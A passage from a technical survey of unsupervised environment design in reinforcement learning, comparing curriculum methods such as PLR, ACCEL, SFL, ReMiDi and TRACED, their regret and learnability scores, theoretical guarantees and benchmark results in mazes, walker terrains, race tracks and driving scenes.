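The original argument for PLR was a heuristic about value errors, without a guarantee like PAIRED's. Jiang and colleagues supplied a guarantee in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, also from 2021, by describing PLR as a game between a student and two teachers. One teacher, the generator, produces new levels, and the other, the curator, selects from existing levels. PLR combines a random generator with a curator. PAIRED has a trained generator and domain randomization has a random one, but neither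 has a curator.

In this version, PLR keeps a fixed-size buffer of levels, for example 4,000 mazes. When the buffer is full, a new level replaces the stored level that PLR is least likely to replay, if the new level has a higher score.

Suppose the curator always picks the levels on which the student's regret is highest. Let $p$ now stand for the share of training episodes that come from the curator, so that $1-p$ is the share on unfiltered random levels. If all returns lie between $B^-$ and $B^+$, then at a Nash equilibrium the student's largest regret exceeds the smallest achievable by at most

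$$2(B^+ - B^-)(1-p)$$

The bound follows from comparing the student's policy with a minimax regret policy. At equilibrium, the student's policy is the best possible for the mixture of levels it trains on, so it does at least as well on that mixture as the minimax regret policy. Replacing the random levels with the curator's changes a share $1-p$ of the episodes. No return can change by more than $B^+ - B^-$, so each policy's average return changes by at most $(B^+ - B^-)(1-p)$. In the worst case, the student's average falls by this amount and the minimax regret policy's rises by the same amount, which gives the factor of 2. The curator's levels are also those on which the student's regret is highest, so the bound covers every level.

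Training on random levels weakens the guarantee because it rewards the student for doing well on ordinary levels at the expense of the levels with the highest regret. In the paper's example, shown here with $p = 0.5$ and returns between 0 and 1, two rare levels look the same to the agent, but one rewards going left and the other rewards going right. All other levels are ordinary.

| Policy | Left level | Right level | Ordinary levels |
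|---|---|---|---|
| Bold left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bold right | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cautious left | 0.52 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Cautious right | 0 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

The minimax regret policy picks one of the two bold policies with equal probability at the start of each episode, so its largest regret is 0.5. But the curator supplies the two rare levels in half of the training episodes, and the random generator supplies ordinary levels in nearly all of the rest. On this mix, a bold policy earns about 0.25 on average and a cautious one 0.26. The student therefore learns to pick between the cautious policies with equal probability, and its regret on each rare level is 0.74.

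In this case, the bound allows an excess of 1, so it guarantees nothing when returns lie between 0 and 1. If 95% of episodes come from the curator, it allows an excess of 0.1.

### Training on less data

If every training episode came from the curator, $p$ would be 1 and the bound would be zero. Robust PLR (PLR⊥) achieves this by updating the policy's weights only after replayed levels. The agent still plays new random levels, but only so that PLR can score them. In the experiments, half of the episodes were on new levels, so PLR⊥ discarded half of the data that ordinary PLR would have learned from.

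The same argument applies when the generator is trained. Replay-Enhanced PAIRED (REPAIRED) uses PAIRED's adversary to propose levels, and the protagonist and antagonist each train only on levels from their own buffer. The generator and the curator both select levels with high regret, so their objectives don't conflict, and at equilibrium the protagonist's policy is a minimax regret policy.

Jiang and colleagues tested these methods with ten training runs each. The maze agents trained for 250 million steps on mazes with up to 25 walls. The table shows their average score in eight test mazes, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average return of the CarRacing agents on 20 copies of Formula 1 tracks.

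| Method | Test mazes | Race tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0.4 | 341 |
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
| REPAIRED | 0.4 | 293 |
| PLR | 0.5 | 408 |
| PLR⊥ | 0.6 | 534 |

On the race tracks, PLR⊥ clearly did better than PLR with half as many policy updates. Both methods scored levels the same way, so the difference comes from leaving the random levels out of training. None of the Formula 1 test tracks could have appeared in training, because the generator defines each track by 12 control points and these tracks need more. PLR⊥ also outscored AttentionAgent, which used much more compute and averaged 477, though that figure comes from a single training run.

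In the mazes, the difference between PLR and PLR⊥ is no larger than the noise at 250 million steps. By 500 million steps, PLR⊥ had made as many updates as PLR had at 250 million, and it reached 0.7, a significant improvement. It had also used twice as much simulation, so the maze results show that its updates are more useful, but not that it uses simulator time more efficiently.

REPAIRED did much better than PAIRED in both settings but never outperformed domain randomization. Replacing REPAIRED's trained adversary with a random generator gave better results. Jiang and colleagues suggest that regret may depend on only a few aspects of a level, which would make high-regret levels easy to find by random search.

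How much curation helps also depends on what the generator produces. Random mazes with up to 50 walls contain much more structure than those with up to 25. After 500 million steps on the 50-wall mazes, agents trained with plain domain randomization solved almost all the test mazes, which left little room for the replay methods to do better.

### What a curator cannot find

A curator can select only from the levels the generator produces. In 250 million steps, with a limit of 250 steps per episode and half of the episodes on new levels, PLR samples roughly 500,000 random mazes, or a few times more if most episodes end early. A type of maze that turns up once in 100 million draws will almost certainly never enter the buffer, however much the agent could learn from it.

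Structured levels are easily this rare. Suppose a winding corridor requires walls on 20 particular cells, and a random maze has walls on 60 of its 169 cells. Each of the 20 cells then has about a 36% chance of being a wall. Treating the cells as independent, the chance that all 20 are walls is

$$0.355^{20} \approx 10^{-9}$$

or one in a billion. Many different corridors would serve equally well, so the chance of getting one of them is higher. But the same calculation with 40 cells gives one in $10^{18}$, so random search soon becomes hopeless as the required corridors get longer.

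The minimax regret guarantee for PLR⊥ avoids this problem by assuming that the curator can pick the level with the highest regret in the whole level space. A real curator can only pick the highest-regret level in its buffer. The choice of parameters also limits training, because no method can train on a kind of level that the parameters cannot express.

### Editing levels that already work

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), which lets a curator modify the levels it has. ACCEL starts with very simple levels, such as empty rooms. After the student trains on a replayed level, ACCEL makes a few small random changes to a copy. In a maze, it adds or removes walls or moves the goal, and in BipedalWalker it raises or lowers some of the eight terrain parameters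 by a fixed step. The student then plays the edited level once without learning from it, and ACCEL adds the level to the buffer if the level's score is high enough. ACCEL can later edit that level again, so complexity builds up over many generations.

For the corridor with 20 particular walls, an edit that adds one wall at random has a 20 in 169 chance of hitting one of the right cells. If every correct wall raised the score and no edit removed one, all 20 would be in place after about 600 edits on average, compared with the billion mazes that random search needed. The comparison is idealized, since a half-built corridor may be no more useful for training than an empty room. Parker-Holder and colleagues state that they assume levels a few edits apart have similar regret. A single wall can break this assumption by sealing off the goal, but that does little harm because such levels usually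 get low scores and never enter the buffer.

The next table shows the average success rate in 12 test mazes over five training runs, and the average return on six BipedalWalker terrains over ten runs. A return of 300 counts as solving a terrain.

| Method | Test mazes | Walker terrains |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 62% | 61 |
| PAIRED | 39% | −3 |
| PLR⊥ | 71% | 103 |
| ACCEL, starting from random levels | 88% | 141 |
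| ACCEL, starting from simple levels | 90% | 203 |

In the mazes, ACCEL did equally well from either starting point. For the walker, much of its advantage came from starting with simple levels, which the other methods in the table did not do.

Another maze experiment tested whether the edits themselves matter. Replacing the edited levels with an equal number of new random ones lowered the average success rate from 79% to 58%. With an editor trained by reinforcement learning to raise scores, the rate was 74%, so random edits worked at least as well. They probably work partly because small changes produce mazes that look alike at the start but have different solutions, which forces the agent to explore.

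Some agents also solved mazes much larger than those they trained in. In 51-by-51-cell mazes, ACCEL's agents succeeded 53% of the time and PLR⊥'s 25%, while all other methods failed. Successful agents roughly followed the left-hand wall, a strategy that eventually solves any maze whose walls are all connected. In 101-by-101-cell mazes, ACCEL's success rate fell to 7% or 8%, compared with 4% for PLR⊥ and domain randomization.

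Parker-Holder and colleagues tested ACCEL on rough terrain and compared it with POET, an evolutionary method that trains a population of walkers alongside a population of terrains. POET produces walkers that each specialize in their own terrain, while ACCEL trains one generalist. Most of the terrains in ACCEL's buffer became difficult by POET's definition, but the agent had not mastered such terrain. It succeeded 12% of the time on new terrains that combined high stumps, wide gaps and very rough ground, compared with 1% for PLR⊥. Its average success rate was only 3% on six terrains that POET's specialists had solved.

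ACCEL uses much less compute than POET. A run fits on a single GPU and takes about 2 billion simulation steps in BipedalWalker, which is less than 0.5% of POET's total according to one passage in the paper and less than 0.05% according to another. To make the same number of policy updates, ACCEL needs about 13% more steps than PLR⊥ in the mazes and 6% more in BipedalWalker.

Unlike random generation, editing can fill the buffer with closely related levels. In a small grid world with lava, Parker-Holder and colleagues compared a buffer of 4,000 levels that received no new random levels with one of 10,000 that did. In the smaller buffer, the descendants of just ten levels made up a much larger share of the highest-scoring levels, and the agent did worse in tests. The setups differed in both buffer size and the supply of new levels, so it is unclear which mattered more. The researchers expect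 that larger level spaces will require actively promoting diversity.

### Rewarding novelty

A teacher that selects for variety needs a measure of how different a level is from earlier ones. POET compares the level's parameters with those of the most similar earlier levels. This can mislead when a parameter has no effect on the task. In Portelas and colleagues' second track generator, for example, a track with new obstacle colors would count as novel. A later version of POET instead checks whether a level changes the ranking of agents in a population, which requires training a population. A third method, DIPLR, compares the student's path through a level with its paths through all the other levels in the buffer. This requires many compute-intensive comparisons and ignores the student's experience on levels no longer in the buffer.

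Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, measure novelty by what the student sees and does. Their method, CENIE, keeps a record of recent pairs of states and actions and fits a probability density $q$ to them, using a mixture of Gaussian distributions. It then runs the student on a new level $\theta$, collects the set $X_\theta$ of pairs that occur there, and computes

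$$N(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|X_\theta|}\sum_{x \in X_\theta} \log q(x)$$

CENIE's novelty score is high when a level puts the student in situations that its recent training has rarely covered. The score rises from 2.3 to 6.9 if the density of every state-action pair falls from 0.1 to 0.001. CENIE ranks levels by novelty and by estimated regret, forms a replay distribution from each ranking, and draws levels from a weighted mixture of the two distributions.

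CENIE improved both PLR⊥ and ACCEL in most tests. ACCEL did better with it in all eight test mazes, and PLR⊥ did better in seven. The effect was clearest in the 51 by 51 mazes, where PLR⊥ rose from under 10% to nearly 50%. ACCEL, which already gets some variety from its edits, did about equally well there with and without CENIE. CENIE also helped ACCEL on five of six walker terrains, making no difference on the sixth, and raised PLR⊥'s scores on the Formula 1 tracks.

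Comparing these figures with those from other papers is risky, because only the comparisons within each paper hold the implementation fixed. Teoh and colleagues report about 55% of the best possible return for ACCEL with CENIE in BipedalWalker, while Parker-Holder and colleagues reported almost 75% for plain ACCEL on a similar set of terrains. PLR⊥'s success rate in the large mazes was also much higher in the older paper, at 25%.

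Teoh and colleagues tested whether CENIE broadens the student's experience. They used t-SNE to project the walker's states and actions onto a plane, divided the plane into cells and counted how many cells each method reached. Adding CENIE raised the share of cells reached from 43% to 55% for PLR⊥ and from 43% to 48% for ACCEL. These figures are rough because t-SNE distorts distances. ACCEL with CENIE also replayed more difficult terrain, whereas plain ACCEL mostly replayed easy and moderate levels.

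In CarRacing, the levels in PLR⊥'s buffer had as much estimated regret with CENIE as without it, or slightly more, even though regret counted for less in choosing them. Teoh and colleagues explain that the value network is least accurate in unfamiliar situations, where regret estimates tend to be high. This may mean that novelty leads to levels with more to learn, but it could also mean that some of the estimated regret is only prediction error.

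A novelty term can also bring back the impossible levels that regret was meant to avoid. Such a level may well put the student in unfamiliar situations, for instance by shutting it in an oddly shaped room, and would then score high on novelty. The regret part of the mixture limits how often these levels appear but does not exclude them.

### From equilibrium to convergence

The guarantees for PLR⊥, REPAIRED and ACCEL, like the one for PAIRED, hold only if training reaches a Nash equilibrium. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) argues that PAIRED probably won't reach one, because the teacher and the student are both neural networks. Optimization theory has few results on such games, and the minimax theorem used in the original proof does not apply to the weights of two networks.

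Their solution is to make the teacher much simpler. They fix a finite set of levels $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$ in advance, and the teacher is just a list $y$ of $N$ probabilities, one for each level. The student, with policy weights $\phi$, and the teacher play the game

$$\min_{\phi}\ \max_{y}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,\text{Regret}(\pi_\phi,\theta_i) + \eta\,H(y)$$

where $H(y) = -\sum_i y_i \log y_i$ is the entropy of the list, which is larger when the probabilities are more even. Without the entropy term, the teacher would put all its weight on the single level with the highest regret. With it, there is exactly one best answer to any policy. If nothing else restricts the probabilities, $y_i$ is proportional to $\exp(\text{Regret}_i/\eta)$. For two levels with regrets of 0.6 and 0.2, the teacher trains on the first 88% of the time when $\eta = 0.2$ and 60% of the time when $\eta = 1$. The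 weight $\eta$ thus does the same job as the temperature in PLR.

In each round, the student takes a gradient step on levels drawn from $y$. The algorithm then scores all $N$ levels, takes a gradient step on $y$, and adjusts $y$ so that it remains a valid probability distribution. The teacher's steps must be much larger than the student's so that $y$ stays close to the teacher's best response as the student's policy slowly changes.

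Monette and colleagues prove that this procedure finds an approximately stationary policy in a finite number of rounds. A policy is approximately stationary if no small change to its weights would noticeably reduce the objective, given that the teacher always responds optimally. For small tolerances, the bound on the number of rounds grows as the inverse fourth power of the tolerance, so halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by 16. The proof assumes bounded rewards and episode lengths, a smooth policy network, and a minimum probability for every action and every level. It also assumes that the score falls by exactly as much as the student's return rises, as regret does.

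This is the first convergence guarantee in the field, but a stationary policy can still be poor. A policy that almost never succeeds on any level has a near-zero gradient on all of them, so it also counts as approximately stationary. The equilibrium theorems do describe a good policy, but training may never reach it. The convergence guarantee applies to the best policy found during training, which is not necessarily the last one.

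NCC, the version that Monette and colleagues tested, departs from the theory to get better results. It trains with PPO and usually replaces low-scoring levels with new random ones, because a fixed random set could be mostly useless levels. It can also use scores that the proof doesn't cover, such as learnability.

The researchers compared NCC with domain randomization, PLR and a method that samples levels by learnability, using ten training runs each. In Minigrid, a path search finds the best possible return in each maze, so the true regret can be calculated. NCC using true regret did much better than every other method on the worst solvable mazes, as measured by CVaR. In XLand-Minigrid, NCC achieved its largest gain in average success, but only when it used learnability, for which there is no convergence proof. In Craftax, a survival game with generated worlds, NCC again did best with a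 form of learnability and roughly matched the simpler method of sampling by that score. NCC also worked better there with a fixed set of levels, probably because more of the random levels were already useful.

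## Do the scores pick the levels an agent can learn from?

PLR and ACCEL train on whichever stored levels have the highest scores, so their curricula can be no better than the scores. Critics argue that the usual scores estimate regret so badly that they select levels the agent has already mastered. They also argue that even exact regret can direct training to levels on which the agent can't improve any further.

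### Two estimates of regret

The original PLR score counts negative advantages as much as positive ones. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang and colleagues used two alternatives that have since become standard. Positive value loss (PVL) keeps the positive advantages and counts the negative ones as zero:

$$\text{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\max(\hat A_t,\,0), \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T-1}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k$$

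Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) takes the highest return the agent has ever had on the level, $R_{\max}$, as a stand-in for the best achievable return:

$$\text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left(R_{\max} - V(s_t)\right)$$

Suppose the value network predicts 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3 in a three-step episode. With $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ set to 1, each advantage estimate is the final return minus the prediction. If the agent reaches the goal and earns 1, the advantages are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7. If it fails, they are −0.5, −0.8 and −0.3.

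| Outcome of the episode | Original PLR score | PVL | MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Failure on a level solved before | 0.53 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Failure on a level never solved | 0.53 | 0 | −0.53 |

PVL and MaxMC both give low scores to levels the agent has never solved, which keeps out the impossible ones. How well they rank the other levels depends on the value network. If the network correctly predicts the agent's success rate $p$ on each level at every step, PVL averages $p(1-p)$, the level's learnability, and MaxMC equals $1-p$, the regret on a solvable level.

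Now suppose the network cannot tell levels apart and predicts the same value $v$ everywhere. PVL then averages $p(1-v)$, and MaxMC is $1-v$ on every level the agent has solved at least once. With $v = 0.8$, PVL is 0.2 on a mastered level and 0.1 on a level solved half the time, while MaxMC is 0.2 on both. PVL is now highest on mastered levels, and MaxMC depends only on whether the agent has ever solved the level.

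Mead and colleagues add that both scores are poor at finding hard levels. The agent tends to do worse on hard levels than the network predicts, which produces the negative advantages that PVL ignores. MaxMC needs at least one good run, which the agent may not have had on the hardest levels.

### What the scores select in robot navigation

Rutherford and colleagues tested the scores on JaxNav, using the best agent they had trained with PLR and MaxMC. They collected 2,500 random levels, with equal numbers in each of ten bands of success rate, and ran the agent on them again to compute the scores. MaxMC correlated slightly with the success rate but not with learnability. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but with so much scatter that it ranked many mastered levels alongside the useful ones. They suspect that poor value estimates are to blame, and the results fit roughly what the calculation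 above predicts for a network that has trouble telling levels apart.

The test used one agent and an artificially even spread of success rates. A second measurement covers the levels that the methods actually stored, and the table gives its averages over training in three runs. The last row is Sampling for Learnability (SFL), the alternative that Rutherford and colleagues propose.

| Levels | Average success rate | Average learnability |
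|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 69% | 0.01 |
| PLR buffer, PVL | 85% | 0.01 |
| PLR buffer, MaxMC | 84% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL buffer, PVL | 94% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL buffer, MaxMC | 97% | 0.01 |
| SFL buffer | 59% | 0.22 |

The agent's success rate on random levels averaged 69%, but the levels had almost no learnability, so they must be a mixture of levels it nearly always solves and levels it almost never solves. PLR and ACCEL removed many of the levels the agent failed, as intended, but mostly replaced them with levels it had already mastered. Measured by learnability, their buffers were hardly more useful for training than random levels.

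### Sampling for Learnability

SFL drops the value network from the choice of levels and measures success rates directly. It repeats the following steps:

1. Draw $N$ random levels and run the current policy on each for $L$ steps, without training on them.
2. Compute the success rate $p$ on each level, and fill the buffer with the $K$ levels that have the highest $p(1-p)$.
3. Make $T$ policy updates. Each uses 256 levels, of which a share $\rho$ comes from the buffer, with equal probability for every stored level. The rest are new random levels.

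The default settings are $N = 5{,}000$, $L = 2{,}000$, $K = 1{,}000$, $T = 50$ and $\rho = 0.5$. In JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues used a smaller buffer of 100 levels and trained only on levels from it ($\rho = 1$). In Minigrid, they sampled 25,000 levels and refilled the buffer every 100 updates.

With these settings, SFL uses more simulation steps to choose levels than to train on them. It runs 10 million steps to fill the buffer in JaxNav and 50 million in Minigrid, then trains for about 6.6 million steps in each. Filling the buffer took only 2.2 seconds of a 38-second cycle, because the simulator ran up to 25,000 mazes in parallel on a graphics processor and no gradients were needed.

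Rutherford and colleagues compared SFL with domain randomization, PLR and ACCEL in four settings:

- In JaxNav with one robot, all methods had similar average success rates on random solvable levels, but SFL did better on each method's worst levels, as measured by CVaR. There were ten training runs per method, and SFL made fewer policy updates so that it used no more computing time than ACCEL.
- In Minigrid, also with ten runs, most methods did about equally well on hand-designed mazes, and SFL did significantly better on the worst random ones. The number of updates was the same for every method, and so, very nearly, was the time.
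- In XLand-Minigrid, with five runs and the same computing time as PLR, SFL beat PLR and domain randomization on both the worst tasks and the average return. ACCEL does not apply there because the tasks come from a fixed database.
- In JaxNav with four robots, SFL clearly did best over five runs. Here the comparison used equal numbers of updates, and on one machine a run of SFL took about 25 hours compared with 18 for ACCEL. Some of the lead could therefore come from extra computation.

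Tuning did not favor SFL. The researchers tuned PPO for domain randomization and kept the same settings for every method. For JaxNav, they then used 60 runs to tune SFL, 90 to tune PLR and 270 to tune ACCEL. SFL's advantage depended on difficulty. In mazes with at most 30 walls instead of 60, it was no better than the other methods.

Swapping scores between the methods shows that the scores account for much of the difference in performance. PLR and ACCEL improved when they used learnability instead of MaxMC, and SFL got worse when it used PVL. SFL with learnability still beat all the other combinations, so its procedure probably helps too, perhaps because it computes a new score for every level instead of relying on old ones.

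A score can work without having the exact shape of $p(1-p)$. One variant excluded only the levels that the agent always or never solved and treated the rest equally. It did worse than SFL but beat PLR and ACCEL in JaxNav, and PLR in XLand-Minigrid. Favoring the hardest of the remaining levels worked about as well as learnability in JaxNav but poorly in XLand-Minigrid. Favoring the easiest had the opposite result. Moving the peak from a success rate of 50% to 60% gave the best result in JaxNav, while moving it to 99% hurt performance.

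### Regret with the answers supplied

Rutherford and colleagues tested whether regret is the wrong thing to maximize, using an oracle version of SFL that had information a normal teacher lacks. It scored levels by the failure rate, $1-p$, and sampled only levels that a path search had shown to be solvable. A perfect policy always succeeds on these levels, so the failure rate equals the regret, apart from differences in how quickly the agent reaches the goal.

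In JaxNav with one robot, only the oracle matched SFL on both the worst random levels and the hand-designed ones. Regret therefore works well as a target if the teacher can measure it. Experiments by Monette and colleagues support this, since NCC with true regret also succeeded in Minigrid.

The failure rate did poorly as a score when the researchers allowed unsolvable levels. A sealed level has a failure rate of 1, the highest possible, although its regret is zero. Learnability, the failure rate multiplied by $p$, avoids this without a path search because $p$ is zero on every unsolvable level. But it also gives a low score to solvable levels that the agent rarely solves. A level with a 5% success rate has a regret of 0.95 but a learnability of about 0.05.

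### Regret that no policy can remove

The oracle worked in an environment where one policy can do well on every solvable level. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when no single policy can do this.

Their main example adds T-mazes to a set of ordinary mazes. A T-maze is a corridor with a left and a right branch. The goal is at the end of one of them, but the agent cannot see which. It earns 1 for choosing the correct branch and −1 for choosing the wrong one. In an ordinary maze, it earns 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

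An agent that turns left with probability $q$ has a regret of $2(1-q)$ when the goal is on the left and $2q$ when it is on the right. The larger of the two is smallest at $q = 0.5$, where both are 1. Training cannot lower this minimum, because regret compares the agent with the best policy for each particular level, which always turns toward the goal. In an ordinary maze, regret is at most 0.9, even for an agent that never reaches the goal. A teacher that maximizes regret therefore ends up choosing only T-mazes, half of each kind, and the agent gets no more practice in ordinary mazes.

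Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. It can happen even when the teacher and agent have reached the equilibrium of the earlier theorems, as the T-maze teacher and the guessing agent have. Any policy that guesses evenly in the T-mazes satisfies minimax regret, whether it solves every ordinary maze or none.

Their refined objective breaks the tie in stages. The first stage finds a minimax regret policy and the levels that the teacher uses against it. The policy's behavior is then fixed in every situation that could arise on those levels. In the next stage, the teacher chooses only from the remaining levels, and the agent can change its behavior only in situations that could not have arisen on earlier levels. The stages continue until the teacher has used every level.

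The researchers prove that each stage preserves the regret on the earlier levels and never increases the largest regret on the remaining ones. The agent behaves as before on the earlier levels, so its regret there stays the same. On the remaining levels it could keep its old policy, so the best permitted change does at least as well. In the example, the agent first learns to guess in T-mazes and then learns to solve ordinary mazes, which look different. Fixed behavior can still hurt performance on other levels. If a new level begins exactly like a T-maze, the agent has to guess, even if another first move would be better.

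The algorithm for this objective is ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions). It runs PLR⊥ with one buffer for a set number of steps, then starts a second buffer and rejects any level that would give the agent exactly the same experience as a level in the first. It trains a single policy throughout, but updates it only on the parts of an episode that could not have happened on levels from earlier buffers. A few buffers are enough in practice.

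Beukman and colleagues compared ReMiDi with PLR⊥, using exact regret and ten runs per method. In the T-maze experiment, PLR⊥ trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on held-out ordinary mazes, while ReMiDi went on to train on other levels and did much better.

In one game, the agent must pull the correct one of 64 levers, and in some levels it can see which one that is. The correct lever earns 1 and any other loses 1, but both amounts are ten times larger when the answer is hidden. An agent that guesses has a regret of about 19.7 when the answer is hidden, compared with at most 2 when it is visible, so PLR⊥ trained almost exclusively on levels with hidden answers. Agents trained with either PLR⊥ or ReMiDi found the hidden lever about 1 time in 64, the best that guessing can achieve. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi's agents always pulled the correct lever, but PLR⊥'s still mostly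 failed.

In another experiment, the teacher could force simulated robots to guess an arbitrary action instead of walking. Robots trained with ReMiDi then had average walking returns between 193 and 344, depending on the body, compared with −50 to 126 for those trained with PLR⊥. The effect was milder in mazes where the teacher could blindfold the agent. PLR⊥'s agents wore the blindfold for nearly all of their training but still solved many of the test mazes.

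Beukman and colleagues designed all these tasks to have irreducible regret, and they acknowledge that it has not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. This is partly because a single policy can often do well on every level, and partly because poor estimates of regret don't consistently identify the levels where regret is irreducible. Better estimates could therefore make stagnation more common. ReMiDi is hard to use outside small problems, because it has to determine whether a series of observations could have occurred on an earlier level.

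### Where learnability goes wrong

Learnability does not solve the T-maze problem. If the agent guesses, a T-maze keeps the maximum score, like the coin-toss level discussed earlier, while ordinary mazes score lower as the agent masters them. If enough of its random samples were T-mazes, SFL would fill its buffer with them. The default settings, which train half the time on new random levels, would limit the damage. Learnability does better in the lever game, where a success rate of 1 in 64 gives a score of only 0.015.

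The score $p(1-p)$ also needs a clear definition of success. Monette and colleagues note that it equals the variance of the return when returns are 0 or 1, and they use this to extend the score to other rewards in deterministic environments. The restriction to deterministic environments matters because chance also produces variance. Plain variance also depends on the scale of the rewards, so a level with returns of 0 or 10 has a hundred times the variance of one with returns of 0 or 1 at the same success rate. And an impossible track can have a high variance if a walker earns points for moving forward and falls at a different place each time.

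Measuring success rates takes many episodes, which would take too long in a slow simulator. If every simulation step took equally long, the settings above would spend 60% of simulation time in JaxNav and 88% in Minigrid on choosing levels. Using fewer episodes makes the selection less accurate. With four episodes per level, an agent that solves a level 10% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding exactly twice, which gives that level the top score. Out of 1,000 such levels, about 49 would get the top score, enough to fill half of the JaxNav buffer.

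SFL overlooks levels that the agent has never solved, even if they require a skill that the agent badly needs. It performed poorly in Mead and colleagues' mazes with a key and a locked door. Mead and colleagues suggest that the final outcome of an episode may be too little information when a few levels are much more complex than the rest. SFL also ranks a maze that requires the key far below any ordinary maze if the agent solves the first 5% of the time and the second half the time. PLR with PVL or MaxMC did extremely poorly too. Mead and colleagues' own score, MNA, was much better at finding mazes that require the key once the agent had solved them occasionally, but it also overlooks levels that the agent has never solved.

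Other researchers have adopted the score despite these limits. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), for example, uses it to select levels, citing the poor correlation of PVL and MaxMC with learnability.

### Measuring progress directly

Learnability is a forecast: it favors levels on which the agent ought to improve. Learning progress measures whether the agent did improve, as the change in its success rate after some training:

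$$LP(\theta) = p'_\theta - p_\theta$$

Learning progress is zero on levels that are impossible, already mastered or decided by chance. A curriculum based on it would therefore stop choosing T-mazes as soon as the agent had learned to guess, unlike one based on regret or learnability.

Noise makes small gains in success rate hard to detect. If the true success rate is around 50% and the teacher measures it with 100 episodes before training and 100 after, the difference has a standard error of 7 percentage points, which is larger than a real gain of 5 points. Detecting that gain with reasonable confidence takes about 800 episodes before training and 800 after. Some teachers use the absolute size of the change so that they also return to levels the agent is forgetting. With 100 episodes per measurement, noise then gives even a level decided by a coin toss an average score of 0.06.

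A teacher can reduce the noise by pooling levels with similar parameters, as Portelas and colleagues did for their walkers. Pooling is less reliable in mazes, where a single wall can make a level impossible. On the Procgen games, a teacher based on the rate of change in returns was barely better than uniform sampling. Scoring levels by learning progress also favors whatever the agent is already improving on, which Schaul and colleagues warn can amplify interference.

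The SHED teacher of Li and colleagues avoids measuring progress on every training level, because its reward depends only on a few fixed evaluation levels. Its penalty for uneven improvement is a multiple of the coefficient of variation of the changes $\omega_i = p'_i - p_i$ over these $m$ levels:

$$cv = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{(\omega_i-\bar\omega)^2}{\bar\omega^2}}$$

where $\bar\omega$ is the average change. With two evaluation levels, gains of 0.2 on each give a total of 0.4 and no penalty. A gain of 0.5 on one and a loss of 0.1 on the other give the same total but a coefficient of 2.1. This discourages progress on one level at the expense of another. However, the penalty becomes very large when the average change is close to zero. A gain of 0.11 and a loss of 0.09 give a coefficient of 14, so small random fluctuations late in training could dominate the teacher's reward.

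### Adding prediction errors and transfer

Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, add two terms to PVL. They split regret into an error in the estimated value, a gap in immediate reward and a gap in future value, and argue that PVL captures only the first. To help estimate the gap in future value, they train a network to predict what happens after each of the agent's actions, and add its average error over the episode to PVL.

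The other addition, co-learnability, measures how much the difficulty of the levels replayed in the next round falls after training on a given level. It is a form of learning progress that credits a level for improvement on other levels. It is crude because every level trained in the same round gets the same credit. Cho and colleagues found a modest correlation of 0.40 between a level's co-learnability in one round and the next, so it is not pure noise.

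TRACED uses the combined score in place of PVL in ACCEL. The table gives average success rates in 12 test mazes over ten runs.

| Method | After 10,000 updates | After 20,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 23% | 41% |
| PLR⊥ | 45% | 65% |
| ACCEL | 54% | 60% |
| TRACED | 66% | not reported |

After 10,000 updates, TRACED performed about as well as PLR⊥ did after 20,000, and each update took only slightly longer than with ACCEL. It is unclear whether TRACED would stay ahead with more training. Cho and colleagues stopped at 10,000 updates because, in single long runs, the results of both TRACED and ACCEL fluctuated after converging.

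Most of the benefit seems to come from the prediction error. In a separate comparison, TRACED solved 70% of the test mazes and ACCEL solved 49%. TRACED solved 65% without co-learnability, but only 40% without the prediction error. In BipedalWalker, each term helped by itself. After the same number of updates, TRACED's average return there was 90 and ACCEL's was 50, though results varied widely between runs.

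The theoretical case is weaker than these results. Cho and colleagues prove that a suitably weighted prediction error reduces the maximum possible gap between the estimate and true regret, but this does not guarantee a more accurate estimate. Prediction errors are also high when events are random, and an impossible level with an unfamiliar layout gets a positive score even though its PVL is zero.

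On JaxNav with four robots, TRACED beat PLR⊥ and did about as well as SFL, without running the extra episodes SFL uses to measure success. That test used only three runs and about a fifth of the original training time.

### Seven scores in a driving simulator

The broadest comparison of scores, *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (Koprulu, Paz and colleagues, 2026), uses a setting much larger than a maze. Its policy controls all the vehicles in traffic scenes recorded on real roads. The paper tests PLR with seven scores on training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 scenes, with three runs for the main comparison. Four of the scores are the original PLR score, PVL, MaxMC and learnability. The fifth is a stricter learnability that counts an arrival only if the vehicle has not collided or left the road. The other two measure how far the vehicles' positions or actions differ from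 those of the recorded drivers.

No score was best for every number of scenes. With 1,000 scenes, all of them except the original PLR score clearly outperformed uniform sampling, reaching 99% success on test scenes up to a billion steps sooner. With 10,000 scenes, MaxMC and the difference in actions did best, each cutting the steps needed by over 55%. With 80,000 scenes, learnability was the best score and improved sample efficiency by 72%, but simply favoring scenes with many vehicles worked equally well.

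Koprulu and colleagues attribute the original score's weakness to crashes. An episode continues after a collision, and the penalty produces a large negative advantage, which raises the scene's score and makes it more likely to be replayed. PVL ignores negative advantages but is noisy early in training, when the value network is inaccurate. Both scores worked better with more scenes, probably because more varied experience made the network more accurate.

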